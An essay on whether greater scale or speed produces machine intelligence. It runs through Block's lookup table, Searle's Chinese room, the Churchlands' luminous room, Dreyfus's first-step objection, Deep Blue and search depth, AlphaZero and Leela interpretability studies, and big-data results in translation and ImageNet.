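1. A very large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time.
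2. The team keeps the conversations in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, and stores them in the machine.
3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence.
4. The judge replies, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

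The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of it. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Block's rough figures imply that the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. A smaller version stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. It needs 10¹⁵ replies for the first exchange, 10³⁰ for the second, and so on.

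| Exchange | Replies to store |
|---|---|
| 1st | 10¹⁵ |
| 2nd | 10³⁰ |
| 5th | 10⁷⁵ |
| 6th | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50th | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one reply, the machine would run out of atoms during the sixth exchange.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives a stricter estimate, which requires an even larger table. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn and counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs each time, so a table for even the first exchange would be too large to store. Over fifty exchanges, these figures multiply to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the table would be impractical at either size.

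Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is testing a claim about what intelligence means. That is a fair defence when the target is a definition, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether an actual machine that talks sensibly might just be looking up its replies in a table. For any conversation of reasonable length, the table would be too large to build.

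McDermott's main objection concerns where the stored replies came from. If people acted out every conversation, the table is a recording of their minds. But if a program modelling a human mind worked out all the replies in advance, McDermott sees the table as a faster version of that program. He argues that we should be willing to grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the program.

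This seems to put the thinking at the wrong time. Someone who copies a logarithm out of de Prony's tables does not calculate it, because the barbers did so years before. Similarly, a program might have thought when it filled Block's table, but the machine that later retrieves a reply only searches. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the evidence for this in its use of language instead of its inner workings.

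### What a small program would need

The look-up table is the largest talking machine anyone has proposed, but one of the least intelligent, because it is meant, in Block's words, "to substitute memory for intelligence". A program that held the same conversation with a trillionth of a trillionth of the memory would have to work out replies that nobody had stored.

Some critics go further and argue that we could explain how a compact program converses only by supposing that it represents concepts, learns and reasons, much as a mind does. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but declines to endorse it. If it is right, a program might be conscious because the computing resources it needs grow polynomially, while a table that gave identical answers would not be.

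Block's counterexample is a computer that imitates you by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. The amount of computation grows steadily with the length of the conversation, not exponentially, but Block thinks that this computer would not be intelligent either. This verdict is much less obvious than his verdict on the table, because the simulation would contain a counterpart of everything that happens in your brain when you think, whereas the table contains only the resulting sentences.

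Aaronson also points out that, since any conversation of limited length has a finite table, nobody can prove from universality or its limits that a computer could never pass Turing's imitation game. Anyone who thinks it impossible has to claim that every program that passes would need astronomical resources, as the table does. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and there is now good evidence against it. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people converse for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a persona, as the human 73% of the time. Even a model with a trillion parameters takes up only about two terabytes, and the computation in a standard transformer grows no faster than the square of the conversation's length.

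### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle proposed a thought experiment meant to apply to any program, whatever its size. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man identifies the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass out other characters in reply. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a native speaker. The man has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. More rules or faster work would make no difference, since the man would still only be matching shapes.

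The image of a man with a book understates the work involved. If the rule book were GPT-3, printed at a thousand parameters to a page, it would fill 350,000 volumes of 500 pages each. The man, working without sleep at one operation a second, would take about 11,000 years to produce each token.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. A contributor to the online discussion of Deutsch argues similarly that an AI could be conscious even if the processor it runs on is not. Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises all the rules and works outdoors. The man would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

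Memorising 350,000 volumes would be such a strange achievement that it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about the result, including Searle's. Searle also assumes that if the man would say he doesn't understand, nothing that happens in his head does. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands no Chinese, but we don't conclude that the speaker understands none. Still, the systems reply shows only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, and gives no positive reason to think the room understands anything.

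### The Churchlands' luminous room

In a 1990 *Scientific American* article, the Canadian-American philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave the reply to Searle that bears most directly on speed. In their summary, Searle argued that programs only manipulate symbols by their form, that minds have thoughts with meanings, and that manipulating symbols is not enough to produce meaning. He concluded that programs are not enough to produce minds. The Churchlands thought the third premise assumed what Searle needed to prove.

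They compared it with an imaginary objection to James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The objector argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that light is essentially bright, and that forces are not enough to produce brightness. As proof, the objector describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the magnet should give off electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark.

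Maxwell's theory explains why a man waving a magnet in a dark room sees no light. The magnet gives off waves, but he is waving it far too slowly for them to be visible. Waved once a second, it produces extremely weak waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while visible light oscillates about 600 trillion times a second. The dark room is therefore no evidence against the theory. The Churchlands suggested that we may likewise see no understanding in Searle's room because what happens there is too small and slow.

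The Churchlands doubted that conventional programs would ever think, at any speed, and put more hope in networks that, like the brain, do many things at once. Searle had tried to extend his argument to such networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people passing messages to one another. The Churchlands answered that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the world's population.

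The magnet's apparent change in kind is partly due to our eyes. The waves are the same kind of thing at every frequency, and we call a narrow band of them light because we can see it, much as we say Engels's platinum wire begins to glow when its radiation becomes visible. But a process can also gain a new effect just by getting faster, in a way that doesn't depend on our eyes. Light knocks electrons out of potassium only above about 550 trillion waves a second, so green light can do it but red light cannot, however bright.

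The comparison with computation is weaker because waving the magnet faster produces a physically different wave, whereas running a program faster produces the same steps and the same answers. If speed alone produced understanding, two machines could go through identical steps and only the faster one would understand. Searle made the related objection that electromagnetic waves have physical effects of their own, while symbols in a program only lead to the next step.

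Speed matters when a machine has to deal with something outside itself. A robot that needs four days to notice a ball can't catch it, even if its calculations are perfect. The ball's speed sets the threshold for how fast the robot must be. That threshold determines what the robot can do, but the Churchlands' critics could still ask whether a robot that catches the ball understands anything.

The luminous room shows that being unable to imagine how something could happen is not reliable evidence that it can't. The objector to Maxwell could not see how waving a magnet could ever produce light, and was wrong. But Maxwell had a theory from which anyone could calculate the frequency needed, whereas nobody has a theory of understanding that gives the size or speed at which a machine would acquire it.

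### Dreyfus and the first step to the moon

Other critics doubted that researchers were moving in the right direction. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that researchers had announced artificial intelligence as a new science at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. The next year one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a paper of December 1965, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that early successes with simple problems proved very little. By the researchers' reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy.

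A man who climbs a 30-metre tree gets closer to the moon by about 0.000008% of the distance, but nobody can get there by climbing higher. The control quantity that matters is speed, and he has been increasing his height. A spacecraft needs a speed of about 11 kilometres a second, while the man at the top of the tree is not moving.

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were doing the same by adding rules and facts to their programs. He argued that people rely on skills they can't put into rules and on a sense of what matters in a situation, which they get from having bodies and growing up among other people. He predicted that rule-based programs would stall outside narrow, well-defined problems.

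Not all of Dreyfus's arguments were good. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm had won 13 of its 29 matches against human players. Chess took much longer than Simon expected, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

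Dreyfus's main prediction held up better. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs with hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. Many worked well in one specialised field but failed on anything slightly outside it. Adding more rules made them harder to maintain without giving them common sense.

The successes came from a rival approach. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguish an early school of AI that used logic from another that used statistics and took the brain as its model. They had more sympathy for the second school's neural networks, but in the late 1980s they still expected that a network would need something like a human body, needs and upbringing to generalise as people do. Language models have none of these and learned mainly from text, yet they can discuss unfamiliar subjects, write working software and prove new theorems. The Dreyfuses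 underestimated how much a machine could learn from records of human life.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early neural network, could learn to tell simple patterns apart, but at the time it looked no closer to thinking than the rule-based programs did. It turned out to be a first step towards far more capable systems. Those systems needed better training methods and new designs such as the transformer, as well as vastly more computing power and data, so scale alone did not prove the critics wrong. The first-step objection rightly warns that early success does not guarantee later success, but it doesn't help anyone tell which early successes will lead further.

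Deutsch made a similar objection in 2012, comparing the hope of creating general AI without first understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. Developers have since obtained many abilities from large networks without knowing in detail how the networks produce them. His comparison therefore no longer holds for abilities in general, though he could still deny that such systems create new explanations, which he regards as the mark of a mind.

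The record does not affect Searle's argument, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. Nor does it affect Floridi's claim, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), that digital machines outperform us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster", as a dishwasher washes dishes without thinking about them. Block had also compared his machine to a toaster, but he had specified exactly how it worked and could point to the stored sentence behind every reply. Nobody can do that for a language model, which regularly writes sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. To support Floridi's comparison, researchers would have to look inside the model, as Dijkstra recommended for the multiplier, and find something as simple as a toaster.

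## Chess: Deep Blue and the claim that quantity had become quality

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also seemed to be thinking, but its designers knew exactly how it worked. On 10 February 1996 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 37 moves in the first of six games in Philadelphia, as Borchers recounts in *Checkmate in 37 moves*. No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a game at normal tournament speed.

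During the game, Deep Blue advanced a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily take it. Kasparov wrote afterwards that he sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He might have played the move himself, he wrote, because it broke up Black's pawns and exposed the king, although he could see no forced way to win the pawn back. But he had thought chess computers would never make such a move, because they judged positions mainly by counting pieces.

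Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue, which could examine more than 100 million positions a second, had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its calculations the move was not a sacrifice.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer reported in TIME that Kasparov had said quantity had become quality with Deep Blue. The remark is second-hand and does not appear in Kasparov's own article. Krauthammer took the idea much further, comparing Deep Blue's calculations to neurons, which produce thought when there are enough of them. He was most struck by the end of the game, when Deep Blue's king was under attack and the machine took two moves to capture a pawn on the far side of the board. One expert commentator called a move "insane", but Deep Blue had calculated that it would win one move before Kasparov could.

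### Looking ahead

Deep Blue followed a design that Claude Shannon, the builder of the maze-learning mouse, had outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains the method, which has three steps:

1. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, down to a chosen depth.
2. It gives each position at the end of a line a score, based on the pieces left and on features such as the safety of the king.
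3. It works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move that is best for them, and plays the move with the best resulting score.

Search depth is measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a complete 12-ply search would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ positions. Programs avoid most of this work by abandoning a move as soon as they find one reply that refutes it. Even so, each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by about 5.6, or about a thousand for every four plies. In 1997 Deep Blue examined nearly 40 billion positions per move, searching about 12 plies deep in general and up to 40 along the most forcing lines.

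Hsu, who designed the chips, originally wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times as fast. Such a machine would look about four plies further ahead, by the arithmetic above.

### What an extra ply is worth

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they gain by winning and lose by losing. A beginner has about 800 points, an average club player 1,500, and the highest-rated human in history, Magnus Carlsen, reached 2,882. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

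*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

At *d* = −200, 0 and +200, this gives 0.24, 0.50 and 0.76.

Ken Thompson, one of Belle's creators, measured the value of search depth by having the machine play copies of itself that searched to different depths. In a first experiment of 100 games, at depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In a second, of 300 games at depths of 4 to 9 plies, the average was 217. Other programs later gave similar results, and strength seemed to rise almost linearly with depth, at roughly 200 points a ply.

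Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that these experiments all had too few games. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. If the deeper version scores 16 out of 20, the best estimate of its advantage is 241 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90 to 640. Heinz therefore played 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, including 2,500 between identical versions to check that the set-up was fair.

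| Depths compared (plies) | Deeper version wins | Draws | Rating advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 84 |

The deeper version always won more games than it lost, but its margin shrank as search depth increased. Its losses stayed at about 11%, while draws replaced many of its wins. Part of the reason may be that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe. If so, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game, however much further ahead one of them looks. Heinz found no depth at which Fritz's play suddenly changed in kind.

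Records of actual programs show the same steady growth over a much longer period. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points. If each extra ply takes 5.6 times the computation, that is about 180 points a ply, not far from the Belle results. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains that computers became exponentially faster, but the number of positions also grows exponentially with depth, so depth and ratings rose at a steady rate.

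Neil Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement requires exponential growth in computing. This is true of ratings, but the rating scale is itself logarithmic, with each 400-point gain multiplying the odds of winning by ten. Ten times as much computing multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four, which is an ordinary case of diminishing returns.

Thompson and colleagues also find that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, which probably overstates the effect of hardware. Software improved over the same decades, and a statistical fit can't easily separate the two effects. They themselves mention a study in which a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

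The ratings show no large jump or sharp bend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump as large as ten years of progress. The largest equalled four years of progress and came in 2008, when the organisation that kept the rating list introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at about the same time.

### Beating the champion once

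Because of the fixed-bar effect, even a steady rise in a computer's rating leads to a day when the champion first loses. The table shows the chance of winning a six-game match, assuming for simplicity that no game is drawn.

| Machine's rating minus champion's | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| −200 | 0.24 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 34% |
| +200 | 0.76 | 85% |
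| +400 | 0.91 | 99% |

At 37.6 points a year, a machine takes 21 years to get from the top row to the bottom. When the headline appears within that period depends partly on luck and partly on the contest. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes a side. The first such win at normal speed came in 1988. Deep Blue won a game against the champion in 1996 and a match in 1997. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), no program's rating passed the human record until 2006. The possible dates for machines overtaking people at chess therefore span 29 years, during which programs improved by about 1,100 points.

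The 1997 match did not isolate the effect of speed either. Deep Blue had scored two points out of six in 1996, which corresponds to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's. IBM then doubled its processing power, which on Neil Thompson's figures would have added about 73 rating points and raised its expected score to 2.6. It scored 3.5 and won. Hsu had concluded from the first match that speed was not enough, so the team prioritised building more chess knowledge into the chips and making that knowledge adjustable between games. The added knowledge may explain why Deep Blue exceeded its expected score, but so may chance, since six games are far too few to measure a rating.

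Kasparov also contributed to his own defeat. In the second game he resigned in a position that looked lost because he assumed the machine had missed nothing, but it had blundered and left him a possible draw. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

### The same search, a different opponent

Extra speed did not give Deep Blue a new mechanism, since a slower version would have generated, scored and compared positions in the same way. But speed let it search further ahead, which could change the move it chose. Suppose White gives up a pawn and later wins it back with a better position. If the search stops before White recovers the pawn, the program counts it as lost and may reject the move. Searching one ply (one player's turn) further can bring the recovery into the calculation and make the same move the program's first choice.

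Such thresholds are real, but they occur at different search depths in different positions. A program's rating averages over thousands of positions, so it rises smoothly. Water freezes abruptly because many molecules change state together, whereas a chess program's choices change one position at a time. Kasparov encountered one of these changes at a critical moment in a game and understandably mistook it for a change in the whole machine.

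The case for a new description is stronger. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the machine's moves were hard to explain because each one came from a search of some 20 billion positions. An opponent needs a much shorter account. Kasparov's first impression, that the machine understood pawn structure as he did, was wrong. After the first game he did better by treating it as nearly perfect at calculating towards a definite gain and aimless when there was nothing to calculate. He changed the move order of a familiar opening, gave the machine no clear targets, and scored four points in the next five games. Nobody would have described a weak program that way, although it might have worked by the same three steps.

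This new description was useful but limited. It led Kasparov to trust the machine's calculations when he resigned a game in 1997. It also failed to prepare him for a move earlier in that game, when Deep Blue declined an immediate advantage and showed what he called "a very human sense of danger" in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*. Kasparov (2010) was much less impressed, calling the machine intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". Its makers had never claimed otherwise. Their manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan in 1996 that the project was "not AI", because people stop using that name for a problem once they know how to reduce it to computation.

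After the first match, Kasparov had asked whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for completely different reasons from a person's. Block would say that depends on the reasons. On that view, learning about the search gave Kasparov grounds to change his mind, even though the pawn move was still just as good.

### AlphaZero learns to judge

The mechanism did change with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). With help from strong players, programmers had written Deep Blue's rules for scoring positions. AlphaZero received only the rules of the game and learned the rest by playing itself, starting with random moves.

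Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these to decide which lines to examine. After the game, training adjusts the network so that it better predicts the result and the moves the search favoured. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which provide better training examples.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading program of the older type, examined 70 million. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Some chess programmers complained that the match settings handicapped Stockfish. Even at face value, the result implies a lead of only 100 rating points, or less than three years of ordinary progress, so the new mechanism did not bring a large jump in strength.

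AlphaZero still relied on a lot of computing power. It searched far fewer positions during a game, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games it learned from. Much of the computing had moved from playing to training. More computing power alone did not cause the change, though. No increase in speed would have made Deep Blue start to learn, so people had to design a different algorithm.

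That algorithm also learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with separate training for each, which Deep Blue's could not do. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no one had managed to write good rules for judging Go positions, so a faster search of the old kind would have lacked a good way to evaluate the positions it reached.

Searching further still improves programs that learn to play chess, though the gains still diminish. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

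| Searches per move | Rating | Gain on previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), a differently trained player's rating also rose, from 2,115 at a search depth of two plies to 2,593 at six, though the gains tapered off at the greater depths.

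Training is a more promising place to look for a change in kind. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could read human chess concepts from the network's internal activity at different stages of training. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early on, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first its judgements depended mainly on the value of the pieces, and the safety of the king became important only later. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that finding a concept in the network does not prove that the network uses it.

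Stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela's network represents future moves internally, before any separate search algorithm runs. Blocking one connection that carried this information between squares made the network much less likely to choose the right move. The network learned this look-ahead in training, without a programmer writing it.

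AlphaZero's play may also need to be described with new chess concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that human games lack, and extracted new concepts from the network. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples to test whether people could understand and apply these concepts. Some of AlphaZero's ideas were new to the grandmasters, whereas the Deep Blue move that surprised Kasparov fitted a familiar human idea.

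Learned judgement can also override a correct calculation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles that Leela's network, playing without a search, solved in its middle layers before choosing a different move in its final output. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of these lost solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles it got right. The look-ahead still worked, but later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers weakened that preference, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Deep Blue, by contrast, gave up its pawn in 1996 because it had calculated that it would get it back.

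## Big data: translation, image recognition and the claim that theory had ended

AlphaZero could make its own training examples because the rules of chess determine who has won. No such rules determine whether a translation is good or whether a photograph shows a leopard, so programs that learn these tasks need examples that people have already translated or labelled. Computerisation produced huge numbers of these examples, mostly as a by-product of other work.

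Around 1990, researchers at IBM built a translation program from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. The proceedings were already machine-readable, and the researchers extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences. The program learned from these pairs which French words tend to go with which English ones, without anyone writing grammar rules for it. Digital records later became far more common. As late as 2000, only a quarter of the world's stored information was digital, according to Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013).

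### A billion words

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested how much a program could improve from more training text alone. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The training examples needed no hand labelling, because any well-edited sentence already contains the right answer. Earlier researchers had trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft, collected a billion words, trained several standard methods on larger and larger portions, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

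Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words. The simplest method looked only at the words on either side of the gap and chose the candidate that had appeared most often between them. Trained on 10 million words, it beat every other method trained on one million. The companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, adds that the ranking of the methods changed with scale. The simple method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the method that ranked last at a million improved a great deal. Researchers who had spent years comparing methods on small collections may therefore have favoured the wrong ones.

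The same paper shows how a linear axis had hidden this. The accuracy of the best existing method seemed to be levelling off on a chart running up to one million words, but it was still climbing steadily on a logarithmic axis running up to a billion. Such a curve shows diminishing returns, with no jump or bend.

More text would not have fixed every error. Banko and Brill examined the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had not appeared in the training text, so a larger collection might have helped. In 42%, the nearby words did not show which choice was correct. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, "your king" would fit the neighbouring words just as well. To choose correctly, a program needs a new mechanism that uses the rest of the sentence.

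### Memorising the web

The Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that translation and speech recognition had advanced further than some easier-looking tasks because people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, which produces examples for machines to learn from. Hardly anyone labels the grammar of sentences unless a researcher pays them to. One project had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook in formal logic. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost about 160 times the world's annual economic output.

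Halevy and colleagues recommended memorising instead. Translation systems at the time were mostly enormous tables of phrases and their likely equivalents, with general rules only for a few things such as dates. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences, up to five words long, from a trillion words of web text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ five-word sequences, but only about 1.2 billion occurred 40 times or more in that text. People use so few of the possible short sequences that a table can cover much of what they write. A table doesn't work for longer passages, because almost every sentence of twenty words is new. Block's table of whole conversations was impossible to build for the same reason.

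They also wrote that many tasks seem to have "a threshold of sufficient data". Their example was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with part of another photograph. In *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (2008), Hays and Efros call their first experiments, with ten thousand photographs, very discouraging, and report "a qualitative leap in performance" with a million. Given unlimited time, 20 people judged 37% of the results to be real photographs, compared with 10% for an earlier method and 87% for genuine photographs.

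The program works the same way with either collection, finding similar scenes and copying from them. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 is similar enough to fill a particular hole convincingly.

| Photographs in the collection | Chance of at least one good match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

This is another example of the fixed-bar effect. The leap was real for anyone who wanted a usable picture, but Hays and Efros give no results for collections of between ten thousand and a million photographs. A common street scene needs fewer photographs than an unusual one, so the average result over many pictures would probably improve gradually, as chess ratings did.

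The advice to memorise did not last. Halevy and colleagues had warned against abstract representations that correspond to no word, because these are hard to learn and to check, but neural networks consist almost entirely of such representations. When Google replaced its phrase tables with a neural network in 2016, it reported about 60% fewer translation errors on average. The new system learned from the same kind of records as the old one, so the improvement came mainly from the new mechanism.

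### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs from the web, sorted into about 22,000 categories. A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li assembled it, paying people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to label the pictures. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, as training examples. Programs then made five guesses about each new picture, and the contest counted an error only if all five were wrong.

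In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million parameters that they trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on ImageNet's full 15 million pictures. Five networks that used only the contest's pictures reached 16.4%, so the extra data accounts for at most about one point of the team's eleven-point lead.

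The error rates on the 2010 version of the test give some idea of the size of the jump.

| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 28.2% |
| Best published result in 2011 | 25.7% |
| Toronto network, 2012 | 17.0% |

At the earlier pace of 2.5 points a year, the last step would have taken about three and a half years. AI Impacts likewise found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The figures fit a change in the rate of improvement better than a single jump. The error rate fell by 9% of its value between the first two rows, and after 2012 it fell to a third of its 2012 level in three years, or about 31% a year. The earlier rate is based on a single year, but the difference is large. Researchers had found a method that kept improving as they made the networks deeper and the hardware faster.

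### Data, hardware and algorithms

The runner-up had the same 1.2 million pictures, and researchers had been training networks in much the same way since the 1980s, so neither data nor a new algorithm alone won the contest. In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" and wrote that the early networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

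The advance can be credited to hardware as plausibly as to data. A single training run of the network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A 1990 desktop workstation, performing ten million operations a second, would have needed about 1,600 years to complete it, even with the same images and program.

The network's design also mattered. A simpler formula for each artificial neuron's output let a small test network learn six times as fast. Switching off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each training step stopped the network from fitting its training pictures too closely. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error on the program's first guess by about two percentage points, although each held less than 1% of the parameters. The arrangement of the parts therefore mattered as well as their number, as it does in Engels's isomers.

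Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* argues that the availability of data determines the pace of progress, because breakthroughs tend to follow soon after the right dataset appears and long after the right algorithm does. Deep Blue's victory in 1997, for example, came 14 years after its search algorithm but only six years after its collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. This comparison makes whichever ingredient arrived last look decisive, and it leaves out the hardware, which Deep Blue's designers had spent those years making faster.

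Exact shares of the credit may not even be meaningful. If a network works only when it has enough data, fast enough chips and a suitable algorithm, removing any one of them removes the whole result, so each could be given all the credit. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu dealt with this by averaging each ingredient's contribution over every order in which the ingredients could have been added. They found better algorithms about as important as more compute for progress on ImageNet. But most of the systems learned from the same 1.2 million pictures, so the finding is little guide to what more data would have done.

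Gupta (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that image networks had grown from seven layers to 101 while the available datasets had not kept up. Gupta's team at Google therefore trained networks on 300 million pictures. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, as it had with the number of words in Banko and Brill's experiments. Scaling laws later described similarly smooth gains for language models.

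### The end of theory

In the summer of 2008, *Wired* magazine announced that in the era of big data "more isn't just more. More is different." The last three words are the title of an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, but the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, drew a very different conclusion from it. His article *The End of Theory* (2008) claimed that petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) were making the scientific method obsolete. Scientists would no longer need to propose a model and test it, because "Correlation is enough." He cited Google, which ranked web pages without knowing why one was better than another, and the biologist Craig Venter, who had discovered thousands of species of bacteria by analysing DNA from the sea while knowing almost nothing about how they lived.

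The physicist had argued that each larger scale needs new concepts, whereas the editor claimed that at a large enough scale nobody needs concepts. The editor's examples don't support this. Venter could treat an unfamiliar stretch of DNA as evidence of a new species only because biologists already had a theory of what DNA does.

The article also quoted Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* that he had never said it, disagreed with it and thought it "a silly statement".

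Physics provided a good counterexample, because collecting more data there made theory more necessary. Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, cited figures for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which would produce 10 petabytes of data a second and store about 15 a year. A year's storage holds a second and a half of output, so most of the data has to be thrown away. A fast filter selects which collisions to keep, and physicists use theory to specify which ones might be interesting.

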